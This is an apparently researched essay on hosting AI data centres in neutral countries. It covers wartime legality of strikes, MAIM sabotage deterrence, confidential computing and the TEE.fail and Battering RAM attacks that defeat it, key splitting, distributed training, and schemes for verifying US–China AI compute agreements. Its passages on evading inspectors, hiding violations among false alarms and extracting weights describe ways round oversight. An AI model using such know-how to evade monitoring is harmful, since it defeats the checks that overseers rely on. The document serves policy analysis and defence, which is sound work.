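The laws of war protect civilian buildings in belligerent countries as well as neutral ones, so a guest's data centre may still be protected after its host loses its neutrality. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets two conditions for attacking a building or other object. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an "effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must bring a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but both conditions bind them as customary law.

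For a data centre, current and planned use matter most. Just Security concludes that storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would all meet the first condition. An operator's contract with an army is not enough, because the particular building must itself be used for the military work. Having once trained a model that soldiers now use elsewhere is not enough either. A site that trains civilian models for use elsewhere is therefore legally safer than one that runs a military model every day.

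Amazon's Gulf sites probably did not meet the conditions. Kahn reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, but nobody has shown that it used these buildings. Pentagon rules normally require cloud contractors to keep the department's data in the United States or on the department's premises. An attacker in doubt about a building must treat it as civilian and must resolve the doubt before attacking, so a strike to find out what a data centre does would be unlawful. Vincent Boulanin, an expert on military AI, told Euronews that the target was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. According to Just Security, the public evidence is too thin for a definite answer.

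If the Brazilian ministry's servers share a building with an army's targeting system, the whole building is a military objective on the dominant view. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz confirmed this to The Intercept (2026), but added that the army may itself be acting unlawfully if its move into a shared commercial cloud makes harm to civilians more likely.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the attacker must then give the ministry's servers. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as one target, so the attacker need not weigh the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must weigh that loss and not cause civilian damage that is excessive compared with the military gain. Under both views, the attacker must weigh foreseeable deaths, for instance if hospitals lost a critical service. But an attacker rarely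 knows which services run in a given building, because operators keep that secret.

Armies must also take feasible steps to keep civilians out of danger. They can use their own data centres, as South Korea does, or put military systems in separate buildings. If neither is possible, they can at least avoid sharing facilities with hospitals and banks. A guest can ask for the same separation in its contract. A host that wants the legal protection to work should also declare the site civilian and let outsiders verify it, because an unverified promise would not reassure anyone in a war.

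### Sabotage to stop a rival's AI

Iran seems to have attacked the data centres to hurt the United States and its partners, not to slow down AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts attacks that are meant to slow down AI, and calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

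Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with vastly superhuman AI could dominate or disarm every other state, and that a state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. In their view, rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage any project that gets close. They can start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power plants and, finally, the data centres themselves. Since every government knows this, none should expect to win a race outright, and each has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

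Critics doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would be stable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the nuclear analogy in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on attacking first, which gives nervous governments a reason to strike early. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one because they can't see clearly how close a rival is. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the red lines are vague and that sabotage might only delay a project.

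Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that the alternatives to deterrence are worse. That may be true, but it doesn't improve an attacker's information, and Arnold's objection seems the most serious. The Gulf strikes provide some evidence for both sides on the question of delay. A few drones disabled much of two cloud regions for more than six months, but most customers soon moved their work elsewhere. A developer with one giant training campus could not move so easily.

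Placing a data centre in a neutral country gives an attacker one more reason to avoid a deliberate, open attack, because the attack would violate the territory of a country that has done the attacker no harm. But such an attack would also be less dangerous for the attacker. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would mean attacking a nuclear power, whereas Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and no allies with a treaty obligation to defend it. Covert sabotage of a training run is also likely to be easier to attempt in a small country with a small counter-intelligence service.

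A Swiss site would therefore probably raise the risk of attack for an American project that China fears. That changes if China has its own work in the building or can check that the project is no threat, because it would then lose something by attacking. The Brazilian ministry has little to fear from MAIM, since no state would start a war over the sorting of hospital patient records. It needs only to avoid sharing a site with a project that another state would attack.

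### Distance, concrete, missiles and copies

Legal protection works only against attackers who care about the law, so a guest also needs physical protection. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out that AWS's fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and do nothing against a drone. The costs in the table are rough, and those for a 500 MW site assume that it costs $25 billion to build, as estimated earlier.

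| Protection | What it helps against | Where it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from likely enemies | Short-range drones and missiles | Long-range missiles, sabotage, cyberattacks | Little to build, but slower replies for distant users |
| Burial | Blast, fragments and small drones | Attacks on power, cooling and cables above ground | No reliable general figure |
| Air defence | Some drones, aircraft and missiles | Large salvos, sabotage, cyberattacks | Over $1 billion for a Patriot battery with missiles |
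| A duplicate site far away | Loss of either site | A war or cyberattack that hits both | About $25 billion for a second 500 MW site, far less for a small service |

The cheapest way to protect a data centre from armed attack is to site it far from likely attackers. Bahrain is roughly 200 km from Iran, whereas Zurich is more than 3,000 km away, beyond the range of Iran's Shahed 136 drone, which is usually given as about 2,000 km. Distance helps much less against Russia, which has missiles that can reach any site in Europe.

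Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. Burial protects the chips better than the service, because the cooling equipment remains at least partly exposed to attack. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a buried 500 MW site still has to release almost 500 MW of heat through that equipment. Spare chillers and transformers, spread around the site, might be a better first purchase than an underground facility.

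One Patriot battery would add about 4% to the cost of a $25 billion site, but firing it at drones would be expensive, since an interceptor costs roughly $4 million and a Shahed drone perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Guns and cheap interceptor drones make more sense against drones like the Shahed, with Patriots reserved for ballistic missiles. A neutral host may also have trouble buying Patriots. In July 2025 the United States told Switzerland that it would delay delivery of five Patriot systems to supply Ukraine first.

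Duplicate sites give the best protection when the same attack is unlikely to destroy both. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of being destroyed each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If an attack that destroys one site has a 50% chance of destroying the other too, the chance of losing both is at least 2.5%, ten times as high. AWS's zones within a region are all within 100 km of each other, and that separation gives much less protection in a war than in a fire. The ministry's second model should therefore be in another part of the world, with enough chips reserved to run it.

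A developer training a frontier model would rarely pay for a second campus to stand idle, but it can regularly save its progress and send a copy abroad. The saved state of a trillion-parameter model might take up about 15 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line could transfer in 20 minutes. In an attack, the developer would lose the campus and perhaps years of computing capacity, but only the last few hours of training.

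## What encryption and secure hardware can and cannot protect from the host

Storing a copy of a model abroad gives another government a chance to take the weights. Encrypting the copy and keeping the key at home protects the weights in storage, but running the model abroad normally requires decrypting them there.

### Data at rest, in motion and in use

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (stored on a disk), data in motion (travelling over a network) and data in use (held in a computer's memory while its chips work on them). Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in motion well, as long as the host doesn't have the key.

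Data in use are harder to protect because an ordinary chip needs unencrypted numbers to work with. To answer a question, it multiplies numbers that represent the question by the model's weights, billions of times. If the Brazilian health ministry's model runs all day in Zurich, its weights and the patient records it is sorting are readable in a server's memory throughout. The operator's administrators could copy them, and so could police who ordered the administrators to help.

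Fully homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting them. Craig Gentry published the first workable scheme in 2009. But Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider such methods too computationally demanding for large AI models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, which decrypts the data only inside a part of the machine that the operator can't look into.

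### From a locked chip to a running model

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the Hopper generation. The chips can't do it alone. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain, the server also needs a main processor from Intel or AMD with similar features. For the ministry, starting the model would take five steps:

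1. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment for the ministry's software. It encrypts this environment's memory with a key that the operator's administrators and their software never have.
2. Each AI chip starts up and identifies itself with a private signing key that NVIDIA fused into it during manufacture. It runs only firmware, its built-in control software, that NVIDIA has signed.
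3. The processor and the AI chips produce signed reports of their hardware and the software they have loaded. This is remote attestation. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the reports with a list of known good values.
4. If the reports match, the ministry's key server in Brasília sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The weights and the patient records travel in encrypted form between the processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another.

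NVIDIA's current Blackwell servers can protect a group of up to eight AI chips in this way, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack with the newer Vera Rubin system.

If confidential computing works as designed, the operator can switch the machine off and see how busy it is, but can't read what it is doing. A Swiss or American warrant served on the operator would produce only encrypted data, even while the model is running. Without confidential computing, customer-held keys protect only stored data.

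Attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology. If the ministry's own program has a flaw that lets outsiders extract patient records, the program will still pass attestation.

### How much slower the model runs

Recent measurements of confidential computing's speed are encouraging, given its past reputation for being slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) tested the older H100 chip at ETH Zurich. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with and without protection on one server with eight B200 chips.

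| Who measured it | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | Inference on H100 chips | 4–8% |
| NVIDIA | Inference on B300 chips | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on four or eight B200s, well-tuned software | about 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |

The calculations are hardly any slower with protection on, and almost all of the delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each task the main processor sends to an AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit, because the instructions travel over an encrypted channel. In a simplified test, generating one piece of text required 181 separate submissions and took 2.4 times as long with protection on. Bundling the submissions into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. An operator with poorly tuned software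 could therefore lose a third of its capacity unnecessarily.

Tuning helps less with training, where chips constantly exchange large amounts of data over encrypted links. If the 10–13% penalty applied to an entire 500 MW neutral site, the 13-month training run estimated earlier would take six to eight weeks longer. The real penalty could be much larger. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, while a frontier run uses many thousands, and they note that protection disables the direct route that AI chips in different servers normally use to exchange data.

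NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both have an interest in reporting low overhead. Their results are close to the university measurements, which makes them more credible. Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead and assumed that the protection works.

### Who vouches for the chips

A guest that uses confidential computing no longer has to trust the operator's administrators, but it has to trust the companies that designed the chips. On an AMD system, AMD designs the processor, supplies its firmware and certifies the keys that sign the processor's attestation reports. NVIDIA does the same for its AI chips, and Intel for its processors. All three are American companies, so the US government has authority over them. It also took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

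The American government could try to order NVIDIA to sign altered firmware that leaks the weights. The chips would accept it, because they check only for NVIDIA's signature. Attestation would reveal that the firmware had changed, but the ministry would have to rely on NVIDIA's assurance that the new version was safe. It is unclear whether American law allows such an order. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it got into the phone another way.

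NVIDIA's attestation service could also stop validating chips in a particular data centre. A model already running would continue, because the check NVIDIA describes normally happens only at start-up. After the next restart, the ministry would have to send its key without the check or leave the model off. Washington can already block new chips through export controls, and control of attestation could give it some power over chips already delivered. A guest can reduce this risk by checking the attestation reports with its own software, but it would still need NVIDIA's reference values for each new firmware version.

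Confidential computing is therefore most useful to a guest that worries mainly about the host or the operator. If the guest is worried about the US government, it is protected from US orders to the operator but not from US orders to the chip designers. If the chips were Chinese, the Chinese government could give the designers such orders instead.

### When the attacker owns the building

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. Two of their attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, used a device attached to the server's main memory to extract secrets that the processor was supposed to protect. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to a weakness in how current processors encrypt memory, which can only be fixed by changing the hardware.

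TEE.fail is the more worrying because it works against recent Intel and AMD systems with the newest type of memory. It also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, SecurityWeek reported, because those chips rely on the main processor's confidential virtual machine. Broken attestation matters more than the loss of one server's secrets because an attacker with the right signing key can produce a valid report for a machine that isn't protected at all. The key server in Brasília would accept the report and send the attacker the key to the weights.

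The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, because its system isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position.

The AMD primer lists the machine's physical host among the parties a customer must trust not to attack the hardware, and treats the new attacks as confirmation that this trust is necessary. For most cloud customers the assumption is reasonable, since a large cloud company would ruin its business by tampering with its own servers. *TEE Anchor* adds that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better because outsiders can't get near the machines.

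For neutral hosting, however, the building's owner is a possible attacker. The guards work for the operator and would have to let the Swiss police in. A guest that doesn't trust the host may turn to confidential computing for protection, but the makers of these products tell customers to trust the host.

Some attacks don't require access to the building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan dates from 2021, so a guest can insist on a newer processor, but someone may find a similar flaw in that one too.

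A treaty like Estonia's with Luxembourg provides some of the protection that encryption and secure hardware cannot, because it forbids the host to enter the server room. The guest can also station its own engineers there and set its key server to withhold keys from any machine that has restarted without explanation. If the police broke the treaty and entered anyway, they would need specialists and equipment to get a model's weights out of secure hardware, whereas an administrator could copy an unprotected model in an afternoon. This makes theft harder, but a government willing to break a treaty for the weights could probably find the specialists.

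### A sealed box with its own referee

Sealing the whole computer against tampering would deal with physical attacks more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second chip called a guarantee processor.

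The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect everything that goes in or out, encrypt it, and sign statements about what the AI chip has done. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. The owner can also set it to destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor's most useful feature for a guest is that it could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other sealed chips could decrypt them. The ministry could approve a few hundred chips in Zurich and a few hundred in Brazil, and a stolen copy would be useless on any others. The hardware could also help rival states verify an AI treaty.

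Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open source, so that Brazil or China could inspect it without trusting an American company. Because the factory might build something other than the published design, they also want every government involved to be able to monitor the supply chain to its own satisfaction. That would be difficult, since nearly all leading AI chips come from one company in Taiwan.

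The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. To keep the rules up to date, the chips could require a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and stop working without one. A single government that controlled the updates would then have a new way to disable a neutral data centre, by withholding the next one. A quorum would prevent that, but the chips would also stop if its members couldn't agree. A guest that wants reliable service would do better to ask for chips whose owner controls the rules.

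In April 2025 these chips were still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected early ones to compromise on security, and an enclosure that could resist a determined government was one of the problems still to be solved. Some of the groundwork has since appeared in commercial products. Blackwell servers, for example, now support confidential computing across several AI chips, which was not available at the time. But a guest signing a contract today still can't buy the enclosure it would need for protection from its host.

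### Splitting the key among several countries

Whoever holds the key to the stored weights can be pressured to give it up. The guest can divide the key among holders in several countries, so that none of them can decrypt the weights alone, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose that any three of five holders should be able to recover a key, *s*. The guest picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and forms the curve

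*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*².

It gives the first holder *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(5), and then destroys its own copies of *s*, *a* and *b*. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out *f*(0), which is the key. Two points leave every possible key equally likely, so two holders together know no more than an outsider. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

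If each holder has a 10% chance of yielding to pressure, independently of the others, the chance that at least three yield is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. A single holder would expose the key with a probability of 10%.

Holders might also refuse to cooperate when the guest needs the key. The table uses an assumed 10% chance that each holder refuses. The last row shows the rule in Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, under which two-thirds of nine founding countries would have to agree.

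| Holders needed to recover the key | Chance that the key is exposed | Chance that the guest can't recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

These figures depend on the holders deciding independently. If one great power can press all five at once, and all five give in, the chance of exposure returns to 10% and splitting the key achieves nothing. Even a 5% chance of this happening, on top of the independent risks, raises the total from 0.9% to about 5.8%. The guest should therefore choose holders so that no great power has strong influence over more than two. Five small European countries that all depend on American trade and the dollar would be a poor choice, however neutral they are. Brazil could hold one share itself and give the others to countries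 that are vulnerable to pressure from different powers.

Splitting the decryption key among several holders protects stored weights, such as a backup. It doesn't protect a running model, because the holders have already released the key and the weights are in the chips' memory. A host that can read that memory can copy the weights without the key.

### Splitting the model itself

Long and colleagues propose to divide the running model among participants instead. Each participant holds only some of the layers, processes the data and passes the result to the next. An attacker could still collect the pieces one at a time by rejoining under different names, so the method keeps changing them. At each boundary, one participant multiplies its outgoing weights by a random matrix *T*, and the next multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse, *T*⁻¹. The two matrices cancel out, so the model gives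 the same answers, but pieces copied before and after a change no longer fit together.

In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, changing the pieces every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3%. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched pieces by further training needed at least 60% of the data required to train a new model.

The method suits large networks of volunteers better than a few governments, because it assumes that any attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the machines. If five countries each held a fifth of the layers, they could put the model together by copying their pieces at the same moment. Any one of them could also stop the service, unless another country held a spare copy of its layers.

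Distance would also slow the model down. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token has to pass through all the layers before the next can start. If each of five international links added 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take about two minutes longer. That delay might be tolerable for sorting records overnight, but not for a doctor waiting for a reply.

### Cryptography doesn't keep the power on

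A host that can't read a model can still cut off its electricity. Good security may lengthen the interruption, because the ministry's key server should treat a simultaneous restart of all the machines as suspicious.

A duplicate site can keep inference running, but a developer would rarely pay for a second training campus that sits idle. The developer may instead be able to spread training over several countries, so that every site does useful work and the loss of one slows the run without ending it.

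Conventional training is hard to spread out because the chips have to exchange results after every step. A Google DeepMind method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces this traffic enormously. Each site starts with the same weights, *w*, and trains its own copy on different data for 100 steps or more. It then sends the change in its weights, Δ*ᵢ*, to a coordinator, which calculates new weights for everyone:

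*w*_new = *w* + *η* ∑ *pᵢ*Δ*ᵢ*.

Here *pᵢ* is the site's share of the data processed in that round, and *η* controls the size of the update. Actual runs also carry over part of the previous update, which improves the result.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending an update of that size over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly an hour. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing updates by a factor of more than 146. If that worked on a trillion-parameter model, sending the update would take less than a minute.

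| Training run | Parameters | Where the chips were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026 | 72 billion | Contributors on the open internet | Roughly level with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B |
| Google DeepMind, reported in April 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | More than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8 billion | Contributors on the open internet | Processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days |
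| SURF and Oak Ridge, reported in October 2026 | 0.6 billion | The Netherlands, Finland and the United States | Continued after sites left, but with a worse model |

LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, so it was almost three years old when Covenant-72B caught up with it. The Pluralis run, described in *Agora* (2026), was even smaller.

Google DeepMind's result is the most promising for model quality. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that models trained with the latest version of the method averaged 64.1% on standard tests, against 64.4% with conventional training. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the coordinator proceeds once a minimum number of sites have reported, instead of waiting for the slowest, and a site that fails can catch up later. The team tested this with simulated chip failures, which reasonably model a power cut but not a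 government permanently seizing a site.

The smallest run is the closest to what a group of countries would attempt. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one model on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart. Sites left four times during the run of almost 24 hours. The coordinator reassigned their unfinished work, 1.2% of the data blocks it had handed out, to the remaining sites, and no data were lost or used twice. But the finished model predicted new text less well than one trained on a single machine, with a perplexity of 34.7 compared with 28.2 (lower is better). A similar run on two of the supercomputers took almost 20 hours, while the single machine needed less than six. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for combining scattered capacity but not yet competitive.

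Scale is a bigger obstacle to decentralised training than technique. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. It expected bandwidth to be manageable and thought organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Governments that pooled large data centres would start with more chips than volunteers have, but still be far behind the American companies.

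Epoch AI also estimates that splitting training across eight sites instead of one reduces model quality as much as losing a third of the compute. At that rate, a 500 MW project divided among several countries might need about 20 months for a training run that a single site could finish in 13. If DeepMind's results hold at a larger scale, the penalty would be much smaller.

The coordinator needs protection too, since every update passes through it. It is small compared with a training site, so the project could keep a spare in another country. Keeping the model secret is harder, because with DiLoCo every site holds a complete copy.

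| Arrangement | If one host withdraws | Who could copy the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| One site | Everything stops | The host |
| Two sites, each able to carry the full load | Service continues | Either host |
| Training spread equally over five countries | About 80% of capacity remains | Any of the five hosts |
| Layers divided among five countries, without spares | Everything stops | All five hosts together |

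If each of five hosts has an independent 10% chance of taking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Confidential computing lowers each host's chance of success, but the attacks of 2025 showed that some risk remains. A developer whose weights are its most valuable asset may reasonably prefer two well-chosen hosts to five.

The Brazilian ministry can keep its second copy in Brazil, which gives no other foreign government a chance to take the weights.

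## How rival states could verify a data centre on neutral ground

A guest such as the Brazilian health ministry wants to keep other governments out of its data centre, but two rival states that have agreed to limit AI must give each other just enough access to show that they are keeping the agreement. Suppose the United States and China agree that their large data centres will run only models that have passed certain safety tests. Each wants proof that the other's data centres follow the rule, but neither will reveal its model weights, its training data or its customers' questions.

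The rival states won't trust each other's chips either. Cankaya (2026) explains why inspecting the chips doesn't solve the problem in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for this kind of agreement. Researchers have sabotaged a chip just by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no parts and is barely detectable even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

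Most plans for verification concentrate on compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a disk, but frontier AI also needs thousands of chips, which other states can detect, count and withhold (UN, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025). After finding the chips, inspectors still have to learn what they are being used for. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that states can't yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to stay hard to verify even then.

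### One scheme, step by step

Harack and colleagues want to do the checking in a "neutral mutually verified data center", a facility in neutral hands that both rivals help to build, inspect and guard. Cankaya works out in more detail how to record what the chips do. With Cankaya's recorders and the Oxford report's neutral facility, China could check an American data centre in six steps:

1. Chinese and American inspectors go through the data centre together. They count the chips, check the wiring and make sure the machines can communicate with the outside world only through a few known cables. Cameras, sensors and guards then watch the site continuously.
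2. A Chinese-built recorder on each cable receives a copy of everything that passes. It sends China only hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from the data. Nobody can work back from a hash to the data, but changing even one character of the data would produce a different hash.
3. The American operator keeps the traffic itself and declares what each part of it was, for example a particular model answering a particular request.
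4. Later, China picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data, encrypted, to the neutral facility. If it sends anything else, the hashes won't match.
5. Computers in the facility repeat the declared work, which is called recomputation. If the declaration was true, the same model with the same input gives the same answer. The computers also check that the model is on the approved list.
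6. Both governments learn whether the sample followed the rules, and nothing more. The facility then wipes the data in a way that both can verify.

The operator commits to a record of its traffic before it learns which parts China will ask to see, so it can't fake an innocent version of only those parts.

Step 5 still needs a computer that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues would use confidential computing, with joint guards to stop anyone from tampering with the machines. Cankaya would have each side bring its own computer and another party supply a third. Optical splitters would give all three the same data, and a result would leave the room only if all three produced it. A splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, so both sides can examine it under a microscope. China's computer would receive American secrets, but it would sit in a sealed room and could send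 out only the matching result. China could still program it to leak a little information by giving a wrong answer, because the missing result would be a signal. The two governments would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

Recomputation is also difficult because chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. To let others reproduce an answer exactly, the operator has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya argues that with this information a computer with different chips can reproduce the result exactly. This would matter in a facility shared by the United States and China, since the Chinese computer might contain no Nvidia chips.

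A reader of the draft objected that keeping a whole fleet of machines reproducible through every software update would be enormously expensive. Cankaya replied that inference is usually reproducible already. The reader accepted this but maintained the objection for training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. The scheme would therefore at first be much better suited to data centres that answer requests than to those that train frontier models.

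The computers can't always determine whether a sample broke the rules. Harack and colleagues consider letting a human assessor look at the data, but a person's memory can't be erased. They suggest that in an extreme case the assessor might have to live and work at an isolated site for years. They also mention that flags visible from far away could announce the verdict from a sealed building.

### How many samples are enough

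Let *f* be the fraction of the work that breaks the rules, and *n* the number of samples that China draws at random. Each sample misses the violations with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* samples miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of the work breaks the rules and China checks 300 samples, the chance that at least one sample contains a violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The table, with figures from Cankaya's draft, shows how quickly this chance falls when violations are rarer.

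| Samples checked | Chance of detection if 1% of the work breaks the rules | Chance of detection if 0.1% does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | practically 100% | 95% |

For a 95% chance of detection, China needs roughly 3/*f* samples. This number doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so 300 samples are as informative at a huge data centre as at a small one.

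But 1% of the work at a huge data centre can be a lot of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to complete a run of that size, or 32 chip-years. The 500 MW neutral site described earlier would hold almost 250,000 chips. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, a run of that size would use only 0.013% of the site's computing in a year.

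With 300 samples a year, inspectors would have less than a 4% chance of noticing the run. For a 95% chance, they would need about 23,400 samples a year, or 64 a day. The site's chips are faster than H100s, so the true number would be a few times higher. That is still manageable if each sample is a small piece of work, such as one answer to one user. Inspectors may also need fewer samples if the government wants to keep its cheating secret, because the risk of getting caught could deter it. On average, it gains nothing by cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught is greater than the benefit.

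The formula assumes that the check recognises every violation it samples. If it recognises only half, 300 samples have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation rate, compared with 95% for a perfect check. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If one honest sample in 1,000 fails because of a software bug or a faulty chip, a batch of 300 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. China couldn't treat every failure as cheating without wrecking the agreement, but if it learned to ignore failures, the United States could hide real violations among them. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of deeper investigations to determine whether a failure was an error or a deliberate breach. The draft doesn't yet describe these investigations, which is its most serious gap.

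### Work that nobody recorded

Random samples can't reveal work that was never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden elsewhere. Random samples help with only the first two. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, largely independent of one another, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another.

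| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did | Rivals don't trust the suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements that reveal missing work | Inspectors can't yet estimate accurately how much power a given job should use |
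| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence the inspected state doesn't want to give | Hard for other states to check |

The sensors would let inspectors compare the chips' activity with the work the operator declared. If the chips' electricity use suggests that they were busy all month, but the declared work explains only nine-tenths of that use, the operator has to account for the rest.

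States could start using the last three layers fairly soon, because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

Neutral ground should make evidence from staff more useful. A Chinese engineer who reports a violation in Zurich doesn't immediately face the Chinese police, although she may still worry about her family at home. The same is true of an American engineer who fears prosecution. This protection would be one of the simplest things a neutral host could offer, and it requires no new hardware.

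### What researchers have built so far

Nobody has yet built and tested the whole system. Researchers have built or tried out several of its parts, mostly for other purposes. Cankaya's draft describes these results:

| Part | What researchers have shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | Software reproduced the exact output of a model with 4 billion parameters | An efficient version, and one for training |
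| Filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic | A working prototype on a programmable switch | A version in fixed circuits, without software to attack |
| Guard that checks results before they leave a computer | A prototype with about 3,500 lines of circuit description | A version that works between several computers whose owners distrust each other |
| AI inspector | A demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude judged from power use and other measurements whether chips were training or running a model | Resistance to deliberate deception |
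| Verified memory wiping | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design | Proof that it works against a hostile state |

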